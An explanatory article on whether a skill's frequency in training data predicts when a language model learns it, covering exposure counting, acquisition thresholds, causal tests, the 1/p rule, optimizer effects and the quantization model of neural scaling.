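# Frequency of a skill in training data as a predictor of when it is learned

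## What does it mean to predict learning from frequency?

During training, language models get common words right before rare ones, and learn most rules of grammar before most facts about the world. A simple explanation is that a model learns what appears often in its training data early, what appears less often later, and what appears too rarely not at all. If this were right, a researcher could predict much of the course of a training run before starting it by counting how often things appear in the data. The quantization model states this idea mathematically, treating knowledge as a list of indivisible pieces that a network learns in order of frequency.

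Language models are trained mostly by predicting what comes next in a text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For one token, it equals the surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half, about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand, and 15.6 bits when the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Training lowers the average loss over the data. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that batch. Each adjustment is called a step. *Language Model Behavior*, a survey by Chang and Bergen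 (2023), gives the usual batch size as 100,000 to 4 million tokens and the usual run length as 100,000 to 1 million steps.

Researchers track learning by saving copies of the model at chosen steps, called checkpoints, and testing each one. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a small model five times, each for a million steps and about 33 billion tokens, and kept 222 checkpoints per run. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000 the models were repeating short stock phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". By step 10,000 they mostly wrote coherent sentences.

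Language models favor "the" early in training because some words are much more common in text than others. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Under this relation, known as Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency of about C/kᵃ, where C is a constant and a is close to 1. If a = 1 and the most common word makes up 6% of the text, the tenth makes up 0.6%, the hundredth 0.06% and the ten-thousandth 0.0006%. In a million tokens, these words would appear 60,000, 6,000, 600 and 6 times. The frequencies of names are similarly uneven. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the training text of OLMo 2, an openly published family of language models, and found 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg.

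### Whether, in what order, and when

A skill is anything a model can learn that improves its predictions on some identifiable part of the data, such as knowing the capital of France or doing long addition. An exposure is one appearance in training of an example on which the skill helps. The skill's frequency is the share of training examples (or tokens) on which it helps. Its acquisition time is the training step, or the number of tokens seen, at which performance first passes a stated threshold and stays there. The acquisition order is the ranking of the skills in one run by acquisition time.

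"Frequency predicts learning" can mean that frequency predicts whether the model has a skill when training ends, in what order it acquires its skills, or at what time it acquires each one. People often move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they can lie. Suppose that a forecaster assumes that every skill takes 1,000 exposures to learn, and then watches a run:

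| Skill | Frequency | Forecast: examples seen at acquisition | Actual: examples seen at acquisition | Exposures actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 800,000 | 80 |

The forecast puts the skills in the right order, but its times are poor, which a researcher who checked only the ranking would miss. A takes three times as long to learn as forecast, and C takes less than a twelfth of the forecast time. Choosing a different exposure threshold would not fix this, because the skills needed anywhere from 80 to 3,000 exposures.

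Whether the model has learned a skill by the end of training depends on when training stops. If this run stops at 700,000 examples, the model has learned A and B, but the forecast predicted only A. If it continues to 20 million, the forecast is right about all three skills, but so is any other forecast that has all three learned by then, even one that reverses their order.

To predict the order in which skills are learned, we need only assume that more exposure brings a skill sooner, other things being roughly equal. To predict when each skill is learned, we must also make the much stronger assumption that the number of exposures needed is either constant across skills or predictable from something else.

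### Frequency and count

Frequency is always a share. The absolute number of exposures up to a given point in training is the count, and the two are related simply:

count = frequency × examples seen

A skill that helps on one example in a million has a count of 10 after ten million examples and of 10,000 after ten billion, with the same frequency throughout. So a claim such as "models do not learn what is rarer than one in a million" has no definite meaning until someone states the length of the run. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, provide a real case. They trained models on the 3.6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia for one, two, four or six passes. A fact has six times the count in the longest run that it has in the shortest, and exactly the same frequency. (A sixth reading of the same sentence may well teach less than a new sentence would, which a bare count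 ignores.)

Within a single run on well-shuffled data, a skill's count is its frequency times the amount of data seen so far. That amount is the same for every skill, so frequency and count give the same ranking. A claim about the order in which skills are learned can therefore use frequency, but a claim about whether or when a skill is learned needs counts. If the data mixture changes partway through, the two rankings can differ, so Chan and colleagues count mentions up to each checkpoint instead of over the whole corpus. Equal counts can also have different effects. In injection experiments, researchers plant examples in the data at a chosen rate, and they have found that the gaps between exposures matter too.

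The literature uses "frequency" loosely, often to mean a count. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for the number of times a fact has appeared in a model's training.

### How researchers count exposures

Frequency is easy to measure for words. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) studied 611 common English words, each a single token, which a program can count without error. The only difficulty is that one spelling may have several meanings. Chang and Bergen suspect this is why their models learned short words later than long words of equal frequency, since short words have more meanings on average.

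Names are harder to count because a search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the football team and the animal, but misses "the team" and "his hometown". Adding known aliases to the search finds more true mentions but also many false ones. Gottesman and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the passages that each method retrieved. As the searches retrieved more passages, the share that were correct fell to 84% for exact matches on the official name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included aliases.

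Their own method is entity linking, in which software matches each mention to a specific person, place or thing. They combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks with a linking program and with coreference resolution, which works out what "the team" or "he" refers to. Precision stayed above 97%. The annotation took five days on eight high-end processors for a corpus about a thousandth the size of the one used to train OLMo 2, so string search is likely to remain the usual tool for large corpora.

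A fact involves two entities and a relation between them, and most studies count it by how often the two entities appear together. Christoph and colleagues record an exposure whenever both appear in one sentence, as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing" do in a sentence about who builds the aircraft. This method can overcount, since Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that many documents contain both "Paris" and "France" but never mention a capital. It can also undercount, since it misses paraphrases that spread the fact over two sentences. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to their models' answers on a multiple-choice test, and it predicts about a 12% chance of a correct answer for a fact with a count of zero. Missed exposures and educated guessing probably each account for some of this.

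Whether frequency predicts learning can also depend on what researchers count. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a language model through fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) as it learned to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The code's frequency in an archive of biomedical papers predicted how fast the model learned the pair, but the term's frequency did not.

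All these methods require the skill to leave a recognisable string in the text, as facts mostly do. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, chose to study facts partly because one can trace a fact to particular sentences, whereas syntax draws on a large and varied set of them. Addition is closer to syntax. It helps a model predict "42" after "17 + 25 =", but also the total on a receipt, the age of someone born in 1950 who died in 2003, and the final score in a match report that lists the goals by half. No search pattern covers all of these cases, and a search for plus signs would also pick up telephone numbers and the names of streaming services. Some researchers study such skills without counting examples. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) predicted the learning curves of composite tasks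 from how closely a model's internal representations of them resembled those of other tasks, and accounted for roughly 67% to 84% of the variance, depending on the model.

The remaining option is to insert the examples oneself. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* because natural tasks have many surface forms. They invented two tasks, a comparison and a form of addition, wrote each example as three tokens drawn from an arbitrary set of 100, and inserted the examples into ordinary training text at rates they chose. The frequency is then known almost exactly, because text of this kind is very unlikely to occur by chance. The drawback is that the invented tasks don't resemble natural skills, which come in many wordings and overlap with one another.

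### Dating the moment of learning

A skill's measured acquisition time depends on the metric and threshold researchers choose. Chang and Bergen count a word as acquired at the training step where its average surprisal has fallen halfway from chance level to the lowest value the model ever reaches for that word, so each word has its own threshold. Suppose chance is 15 bits, and surprisal eventually falls to 5 bits for one word but only to 13 for another. The thresholds are then 10 and 14 bits. The model may well reach 14 bits on the second word before it reaches 10 on the first, in which case the second word counts as acquired earlier, even though the model ends up predicting it worse. Under a fixed threshold of 10 bits, the model would never acquire the second word.

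Chang and Bergen also express acquisition times as logarithms of the step. This is sensible for a process that is fast at first and slow later, but it makes large errors in forecasts of late events look small. An error of 0.1 on their scale is about 26 steps at step 100 and about 130,000 steps at step 500,000. The spacing of checkpoints adds further uncertainty about timing. Chang and colleagues' checkpoints were 100 steps apart at the start of training and 25,000 apart at the end.

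When a skill counts as learned also depends on how forgetting is treated. Chang and colleagues date a token's acquisition to when its smoothed curve first crosses the threshold, and they measure later forgetting separately. A stricter rule requires performance to stay above the threshold. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that went through the same set of documents 100 times. Its recall of facts peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, but its loss on the text never rose again, so loss alone would not have revealed the forgetting. By the first rule, the model learned many of those facts within five passes, while by the stricter rule it hardly learned them.

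Accuracy can also mislead by making a model appear to have a skill it lacks. Chan and colleagues asked models which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62), so a model that picks the more frequently mentioned country will often be right. At the earliest public checkpoint of the largest OLMo 2 model, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of such tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequently mentioned answer is usually wrong. An accuracy threshold on the "larger" question alone could therefore make the skill seem to have been learned far earlier than it was.

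Christoph and colleagues doubt that there is a clear moment when a fact is learned, and they model the probability of a correct answer as a smooth function of how often the fact appears in the training data. This seems the better approach for predicting whether a fact is learned. To say when facts are learned, or in what order, researchers still have to choose a threshold, and they should check that their conclusion holds at other thresholds.

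### Correlation and cause

Even if the counts are good, the threshold is reasonable, and frequent skills do come first, frequency may not be the reason. In Chang and Bergen's data, the logarithm of a word's frequency correlates at −0.49 with its length and at −0.64 with its concreteness, so an effect of either could be mistaken for an effect of frequency. They put all the variables into one regression to address this, but that only works for variables that someone has thought of and measured.

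Elazar and colleagues made the reasoning explicit. They drew a graph of what they assumed to influence what, and used it to find which variables Z they had to hold fixed in order to isolate the effect of a data statistic X on a model's answer Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The right-hand side is calculated by grouping cases with the same z, measuring the relation within each group, and averaging the results, weighting by group size. The method is attractive because it requires no retraining. They found that co-occurrence influenced the answers of the 32 models they examined, but the estimate depends on the graph being correct, and a confounder missing from the graph still biases it.

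The direct way to test the effect of frequency is to change the data and train again. Chan and colleagues selected text so that all countries got roughly equal numbers of mentions, and the early tendency to name the familiar country became much weaker. They concede that this also changed the text's subject matter, because it removed some passages on American politics and added others on topics such as the fruits of Madagascar. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing runs that differ only in how often a planted task appears, so any consistent difference in learning comes from that frequency.

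Nadkarni and colleagues edit the natural documents that seem relevant to a fact, retrain from a saved checkpoint, and compare the new model with the original. They define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change in the data, which doesn't rule out other causes. In their case studies, the results supported the link between co-occurrence and what models know, but left part of the models' behaviour unexplained.

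## Why would a more frequent skill be learned earlier?

Examples of a frequent skill turn up sooner in training than examples of a rare one. They also make up more of the average loss, so they have more influence on each gradient descent step. Under simple assumptions, each effect makes acquisition time proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency, so a skill half as frequent takes twice as long to learn.

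### Waiting for examples

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses one of the simplest possible learners. Each training example pairs a feature, such as a word, with its correct label, and the learner stores every pair. It returns the right label for any feature it has stored and fails on any other, so it learns each feature at the first exposure.

If a feature has frequency θ, a random example misses it with probability 1 − θ, and n independent examples all miss it with probability

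(1 − θ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−θn)

For a feature that appears once in 1,000 examples, the chance of not having seen it yet is 90% after 100 examples, 37% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 5,000. The average wait for the first exposure is 1/θ examples, so even this learner, which uses no gradients, follows the 1/p rule on average.

The learner makes an error when a test example contains a feature it never saw in training. The expected error after n examples is the sum of θ(1 − θ)ⁿ over all features, where θ is the probability that an example contains a given feature. Common features add little to this sum because the learner has almost certainly seen them, and very rare features each add little because they seldom appear in tests. The largest contributions come from features with θ close to 1/n. A feature ten times as common as that remains unseen with probability about 0.00005, while one ten times rarer remains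 unseen with probability about 0.9. The features being learned at any point are therefore mostly those with θ near 1/n, and they become steadily rarer as n grows.

A neural network changes its parameters only slightly at each step, so it usually needs more than one example to learn a skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network learns a skill once the data contain some fixed number of exposures, τ. After n examples, the expected number of exposures to a skill with frequency p is pn, which reaches τ when n = τ/p. Raising τ multiplies every expected acquisition time by the same factor, so it doesn't change the expected order, but it greatly reduces the role of chance.

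Suppose that skill A is twice as frequent as skill B, and that no example helps with both. Each example that helps with one of them belongs to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. If τ = 1, the model first learns whichever skill appears first, so it learns B before A a third of the time.

For a larger τ, consider the first 2τ − 1 relevant examples. Exactly one of the two skills must have at least τ of them: both would require 2τ examples, and if neither did, there could be at most 2τ − 2. The skill with at least τ is the one that got to τ first. The probability that B wins is therefore the probability that at least τ of these examples belong to B:

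P(B first) = Σ C(2τ − 1, j) · (1/3)ʲ · (2/3)^(2τ−1−j), summed over j from τ to 2τ − 1

Here C(2τ − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose which j examples belong to B. With τ = 100 there are 199 relevant examples, and the expected number belonging to B is about 66, with a standard deviation of 6.7. For B to be learned first, at least 100 must belong to it, which is five standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds, and for a pair of skills whose frequencies differ by only 10%.

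| Exposure threshold τ | Chance that the rarer skill comes first, A twice as frequent | Chance that the rarer skill comes first, A 10% more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 48% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 42% |
| 100 | about 1 in 1.6 million | 25% |

Chance variation in the wait averages out over many exposures. The wait for one exposure has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of nearly the same size. The wait for τ exposures has a mean of τ/p and a standard deviation of about √τ/p, so the relative spread is about 1/√τ, or 10% when τ is 100. Frequency should therefore determine the order of skills whose frequencies are far apart, but skills with nearly equal frequencies could be learned in either order. A run that reverses two such skills is hardly evidence against the theory.

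### How frequency sets the speed of gradient descent

Hutter's learner only has to see a feature to learn it. A network also has to change its parameters from their initial values to ones that work, and frequency affects how fast they change.

Suppose that each skill k has its own parameter w_k and that L_k is the loss on the examples where that skill helps. The average loss is a sum weighted by frequency:

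L = p₁L₁(w₁) + p₂L₂(w₂) + p₃L₃(w₃) + …

Gradient descent with learning rate η moves each parameter against the slope of L. Only one term contains w_k, so

dw_k/dt = −η · p_k · L_k′(w_k)

Now measure time for each skill on its own clock, s = p_k · t. Dividing both sides by p_k gives

dw_k/ds = −η · L_k′(w_k)

The frequency has disappeared. If all the skills have the same loss function and the same starting point, they all follow the same curve in s, and all pass the performance threshold at the same value s*. In ordinary time, that happens at

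t_k = s*/p_k

Since p × t is proportional to the number of times the skill has appeared in training, the rule also implies that every skill needs the same number of exposures. Michaud and colleagues' constant τ therefore follows from gradient descent when the skills are equally hard, and doesn't need to be assumed separately.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) work through a case in which each skill's loss is ½w², where w is the skill's remaining error. Each step multiplies w_k by (1 − ηp_k), where η is the learning rate and p_k is the share of examples that skill k helps on. With η = 1, the error halves in 7 steps for a skill that helps on 10% of examples, 69 steps for one that helps on 1%, and 693 steps for one that helps on 0.1%. A higher learning rate would speed up all three, but raising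 it beyond 1/p₁, where p₁ is the share for the most frequent skill, makes training unstable on that skill. This limits how fast the other skills can be learned.

They also showed that slow learning of rare items doesn't depend on random sampling. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and kept the ten original classes at about 5,000 images each. They then created about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and adding a distinct barcode in the corner. Each group made up half the data. Gradient descent still made almost no progress on the rare half, even though every step used the whole dataset and so included every class.

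High frequency speeds learning only when the examples have something in common. Kunstner and colleagues constructed unbalanced datasets on which gradient descent fitted rare and common classes equally fast. They made every input nearly orthogonal to every other, so adjusting the model for one example barely changed its output on any other. A class with 5,000 such examples then amounts to 5,000 separate things to memorise, each appearing once in the dataset. This is why the definition of an exposure requires that the same skill helps each time.

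### A gradual pull and a sudden rise

In the ½w² case, progress is fastest at the start and then slows. Real networks often make no visible progress on a task for a long time and then learn it quickly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) explains how the steady pull of gradient descent can produce this pattern.

Their test problem, multitask sparse parity, comes from Michaud and colleagues. The input is a string of bits. One part of the string specifies a task, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s at three positions in the rest of the string is odd or even. Each task uses its own three positions, which the network has to discover. The tasks are equally hard by design, and the experimenters choose how often each one appears.

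The solvable model stands in for the network. For each skill it has two parameters, a and b, and the strength of the skill is their product, R = ab. Training must raise R from almost nothing to a target S. The product imitates a network with two layers, in which neither layer is of any use without the other. The slope with respect to a is proportional to b, and vice versa, so when both are tiny, both barely move. As one grows, it speeds up the other. If they start equal, the strength obeys

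dR/dt = 2ηp · R · (S − R)

The factor R keeps growth slow at first, and the factor (S − R) stops it at the end. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · e^(−2ηpSt))

where R₀ is the initial strength. Frequency appears only in the exponent, multiplied by t, so the skills again share one curve in p × t.

The rise can be sudden. If R₀ is a millionth of S and time is measured in units of 1/(2ηpS), the skill reaches 10% of full strength at 11.6 units and 90% at 16.0. For nearly three-quarters of the time it takes to reach 90%, a test of the skill would show almost nothing, although the parameters were growing at a steady exponential rate. A skill half as frequent takes twice as long, so it reaches 10% at 23.2 of the same units, well after the first skill is essentially complete.

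A real network must also find the right bits, which are built into the solvable model. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one constant, which slows learning in the model by a factor of 22. They fitted it to a two-layer network learning a single task. With the constant fixed, the model predicted when a network trained on five tasks of unequal frequency would begin to learn each of them. In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the time at which the k-th task reached 5% of full strength grew as k^1.9. Since the k-th task's frequency fell as k^−1.9, this matches the 1/p rule, under which the fifth task takes about 21 times as long as the first.

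Nam and colleagues tested exposure thresholds separately by training networks on fixed datasets of different sizes. A threshold of 800 examples per task fit the results for both the network with one task and the network with five. With far fewer than 800 examples, the network learned even less than the model predicted. They suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare task as noise in the common ones.

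The network began learning each task at about the predicted time but took longer than predicted to finish, because several neurons contribute to each task and some of them learn slowly. The 1/p rule would therefore fit less well if acquisition time were defined by 95% accuracy rather than by the first signs of learning. The test was also about as favourable to the rule as possible, because the five puzzles did not overlap and were equally difficult.

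### How the optimizer changes the rule

So far the update has been proportional to the gradient. But developers train most language models with Adam, an optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that rescales each parameter's step. Adam keeps a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If all of a parameter's gradients become ten times smaller, both the first average and the divisor do too, so the step stays the same size.

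Sign descent is a simplified version that is easier to analyse. It moves every parameter by a fixed amount η and takes only the direction from the gradient. Since p is positive, it has no effect on the sign:

change in w_k = −η · sign(p_k · L_k′) = −η · sign(L_k′)

Sign descent can learn a rare skill as fast as a common one if the two use separate parameters. For a simple classifier in which each class has its own input, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on a class of frequency p falls in proportion to 1/(pt) under gradient descent, where t is training time. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on p. They concede that this set-up favours sign descent, because each input lines up with a separate set of parameters. If real training worked this way, frequency wouldn't predict the order in which skills are learned.

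Kunstner and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text and divided the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the data. Plain gradient descent on small batches made little or no progress on the rare groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. Adam also learned both halves of the barcoded digits. When they gave rare classes more weight in the loss, gradient descent improved, as expected if low frequency was holding it back.

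In a real network, however, skills share parameters, so a frequent skill can delay a rare one even under sign descent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models two skills as two directions in a space of 1,000 parameters, with nearly every parameter contributing to both. The common skill almost always contributes the larger part of a parameter's gradient and so determines its sign. Almost every parameter therefore moves in the direction that improves the common skill until the model has learned it, and only then does the rare skill improve quickly. Under sign descent, the rare skill took about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. With plain gradient descent, its learning time grew roughly as 1/p, and with Adam it grew at a rate somewhere in between.

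They saw something similar in a small network learning two parity tasks with Adam. The second task was a tenth as frequent as the first, so the 1/p rule predicts that it would take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long. The rule predicted the order correctly but overestimated the second task's learning time by a factor of about five. The tasks were equally difficult, so the optimizer alone can cause an error this large.

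Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how these differences affect learning time when tokens follow Zipf's law. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Theirs uses squared error, so each gradient step multiplies the error in the predictions that follow token i by 1 − ηp_i, as in the ½w² case. If p_i is proportional to 1/i and the learning rate is as high as stability comfortably allows, this factor is 1 − 1/i, so the model needs on the order of i steps to learn what follows the i-th most common token.

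Zipf's law makes this a problem, because each tenfold range of ranks holds about the same share of the text. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, ranks 1,000 to 10,000 account for roughly a quarter of the loss and take ten times as long to learn as ranks 100 to 1,000. To cut the reducible loss to a fraction ε of its initial value, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as d^(1−ε), where d is the vocabulary size. For d = 10,000, removing 90% of the reducible loss takes about 40 times as many steps as removing half of it. Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to √d, provided the step size is tuned to the length of the run. Both predictions held fairly well when Kunstner and Bach tested them on web text with vocabularies of up to 32,000 tokens. They estimate that sign descent has about a hundredfold advantage for commonly used vocabulary sizes.

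Under sign descent, acquisition time in this model depends on how far a parameter has to move. Each parameter starts at zero and moves by η per step toward the probability that one token follows another. A probability of 0.5 therefore takes fifty times as many steps as one of 0.01, whether the current token is "the" or a word that occurs once in a million. Gradient descent can be faster than sign descent when frequencies fall more steeply than in Zipf's law, because a few common items then account for most of the loss. In that case, the number of steps gradient descent needs to make good progress doesn't grow with the vocabulary, while sign descent still needs on the order of √d steps.

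*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses another limit on Adam's help for rare tokens, using a model that learns only how common each token is. The gradient pushes a token's probability down slightly whenever the token is absent and up hard when it appears. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance at the token's true frequency. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which is greatest just after the token appears, so it weakens the upward push more than the many downward ones. The predicted probability of a rare enough token therefore settles below its true frequency, and lowering the learning rate doesn't fix this.

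With batches of 4,096 tokens and a common setting of Adam's running average, Kar's formula predicts that a token occurring 12 times in a million gets about 77% of its proper probability, and one ten times rarer gets about 3%. The formula assumes that appearances are evenly spaced. When simulations spaced them randomly, the shortfall for such rare tokens was larger. The bias shrinks as batches grow, so it is a problem mainly for small batches and extremely rare tokens. With a million tokens per batch, which is ordinary for a large model, a token that appears once in 20 million would still get about 77%.

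Newer optimizers may reduce the differences further. Tan (2025) reports in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that models trained with Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of parameters together, learn rare classes more evenly than models trained with Adam. The relation between frequency and acquisition time therefore depends partly on the training method, and a relation measured with one optimizer may not hold with another.

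### What the 1/p rule assumes

The derivation of t = s*/p relied on several premises, each of which real training could violate:

1. Equal difficulty. All skills start from the same loss, end at the same loss and follow the same curve between. If one skill needs c times as many exposures as another, its time is proportional to c/p. There is little reason to expect c to be constant. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), for instance, the number of examples needed to learn data built from nested rules grows exponentially with the number of levels.
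2. Independence. Each skill has its own parameters, each example involves one skill, and learning one skill makes no other easier or harder. Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption for simplicity and say that it may not be fully realistic. A skill that builds on another can't come before it, however frequent it is.
3. Spare capacity. The model has room for every skill, so learning one never requires giving up another.
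4. No forgetting. Whatever the model gains from one exposure lasts until the next. Hutter's learner satisfies this perfectly, since it never deletes anything. If gains fade, a rare skill loses more of them in its longer gaps, and it will take longer than 1/p predicts or never arrive.
5. Plain gradient descent on a constant mixture of data. A learning rate that changes during the run does less harm than a different optimizer: it stretches or compresses time for every skill alike, so the order stays the same.

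The predicted order can hold even when the first premise is far from true. If learning time is proportional to c/p, a rarer skill is learned first only if it is easier by a larger factor than it is rarer. Frequencies in text vary by factors of thousands or millions, so difficulty would have to vary by as much to reverse the order of the most and least frequent skills. The order is less robust with Adam. If a tenfold drop in frequency always doubled the learning time, as in Liu and colleagues' parity experiment, a hundredfold drop would only quadruple it. A skill that was a hundred times rarer would then be learned first if it were more than four times as easy.

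## What does the quantization model predict, and how well does it hold?

The 1/p rule describes one skill at a time. The quantization model applies the same reasoning to a whole list of skills to derive how average loss should fall as a network grows or trains for longer. Michaud and colleagues proposed it to reconcile two observations about large models. Average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as researchers add parameters or data, but particular abilities often appear suddenly, with a model able to do a task that a somewhat smaller one can't do at all. The quantization model treats the smooth curve as the sum of many small jumps.

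The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. What a network must know to predict its data breaks up into quanta, which are indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge. The network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in order, starting with the most useful. A bigger model or a longer run simply gets further down the list.
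3. The frequencies with which the quanta help follow a power law.

The second hypothesis ranks quanta by utility, which is frequency multiplied by how much the quantum reduces the loss where it applies. A quantum that is half as frequent as another but reduces the loss three times as much each time it applies should be learned first. The simplest version of the model assumes that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount. In that case, utility and frequency give the same ranking.

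### From a list of skills to a loss curve

Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most frequent to the least. The third hypothesis says that the k-th has frequency

p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all positive integers k. Dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to 1. With α = 0.4, the most frequent quantum helps on 32% of examples, the tenth on 1.3% and the hundredth on 0.05%.

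Suppose that each example depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its examples from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a·(p₁ + … + p_n) + b·(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) = a + (b − a)·(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

Replacing the last sum by an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α·ζ(1+α))

The constant a is the minimum loss. The excess above it falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of quanta learned. With α = 0.4, about 31% of the original excess remains after 10 quanta, 13% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n reduces the excess to about 40% of its previous value.

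The power law doesn't depend much on the assumption that all quanta reduce loss by the same amount. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case in which the network, before it learns a quantum, can only guess tokens according to their overall frequency, so rarer quanta reduce loss more each time they are used. The result is the same power law plus a term with an extra factor of log n, which matters less as n grows.

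To predict real training from this, we need to know how many quanta a network can learn. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C of them, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α).

Excess loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters because each further quantum is rarer than the last. If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last quantum it can learn from D training examples is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n falls as n^(−(1+α)), the number of quanta learned grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). If α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times the parameters but about 25 times the data.

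When a model trains in a single pass over fresh data, its progress may be limited by how fast it learns rather than by the number of examples. By the 1/p rule, the n-th quantum takes n^(1+α) times as many steps to learn as the first, so the excess loss after S steps falls as S^(−α/(1+α)), the same exponent as for data.

| Increased tenfold | Exponent of the excess loss | Value for α = 0.4 | Quanta learned | Excess loss remaining |
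|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.40 | 10 times as many | 40% |
| Training examples | α/(1+α) | 0.29 | 5.2 times as many | 52% |
| Training steps | α/(1+α) | 0.29 | 5.2 times as many | 52% |

Halving the excess loss therefore takes 5.7 times the parameters, or 11 times the data.

The quantization model predicts that the data exponent equals the parameter exponent divided by one plus the parameter exponent, which can be tested without identifying any individual quanta. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a range of earlier scaling studies and judged the evidence as a whole too messy to support or contradict the model. In one large set of experiments, though, most of the data exponents were smaller than the parameter exponents, as the model predicts.

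### Five hundred parity puzzles

Michaud and colleagues then built a dataset that satisfies the hypotheses by construction, to test whether networks trained on it behave as predicted. They used multitask sparse parity, the odd-or-even puzzles that Nam and colleagues later modelled, with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4. Three of 100 positions decide each answer, so the network has to find the right set out of 161,700 possible sets.

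The frequencies follow the power law, so the most common subtask makes up about 34% of the data and the rarest about one example in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and were trained with Adam. Single-pass training ran for 200,000 steps with 20,000 fresh examples per step, so the rarest subtask appeared about once per step on average. To study the effect of limited data, the experimenters instead trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and stopped where the test loss was lowest.

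The loss curves for individual subtasks largely matched the theory's predictions. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, from most to least common, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly. Similarly, each subtask had a rough network size and training set size below which the networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

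Michaud and colleagues expected the time to learn a subtask to be proportional to p^(−1), where p is the subtask's frequency in the training data, but it was closer to p^(−0.81). They counted a subtask as learned once its test loss fell below 0.1 bits (guessing gives 1 bit).

If one skill is ten times rarer than another, the 1/p rule predicts that it will take ten times as long to learn, but the fitted relation gives 6.5 times. The rarer skill also needs only about 65% as many exposures as the common one, so no single exposure threshold fits both. The error grows with the gap in frequency. For a skill a hundred times rarer, the fitted relation gives 42 times as long instead of 100. Frequencies across the whole list differ by a factor of about 6,000. If the fitted line holds that far, extrapolating from the most common subtask with the 1/p rule would overestimate the learning time for the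 rarest about fivefold, though it would still predict the correct order of learning.

The Adam optimizer is a likely reason for this departure from the rule. Liu and colleagues' parity experiment also used Adam, and its results departed further in the same direction.

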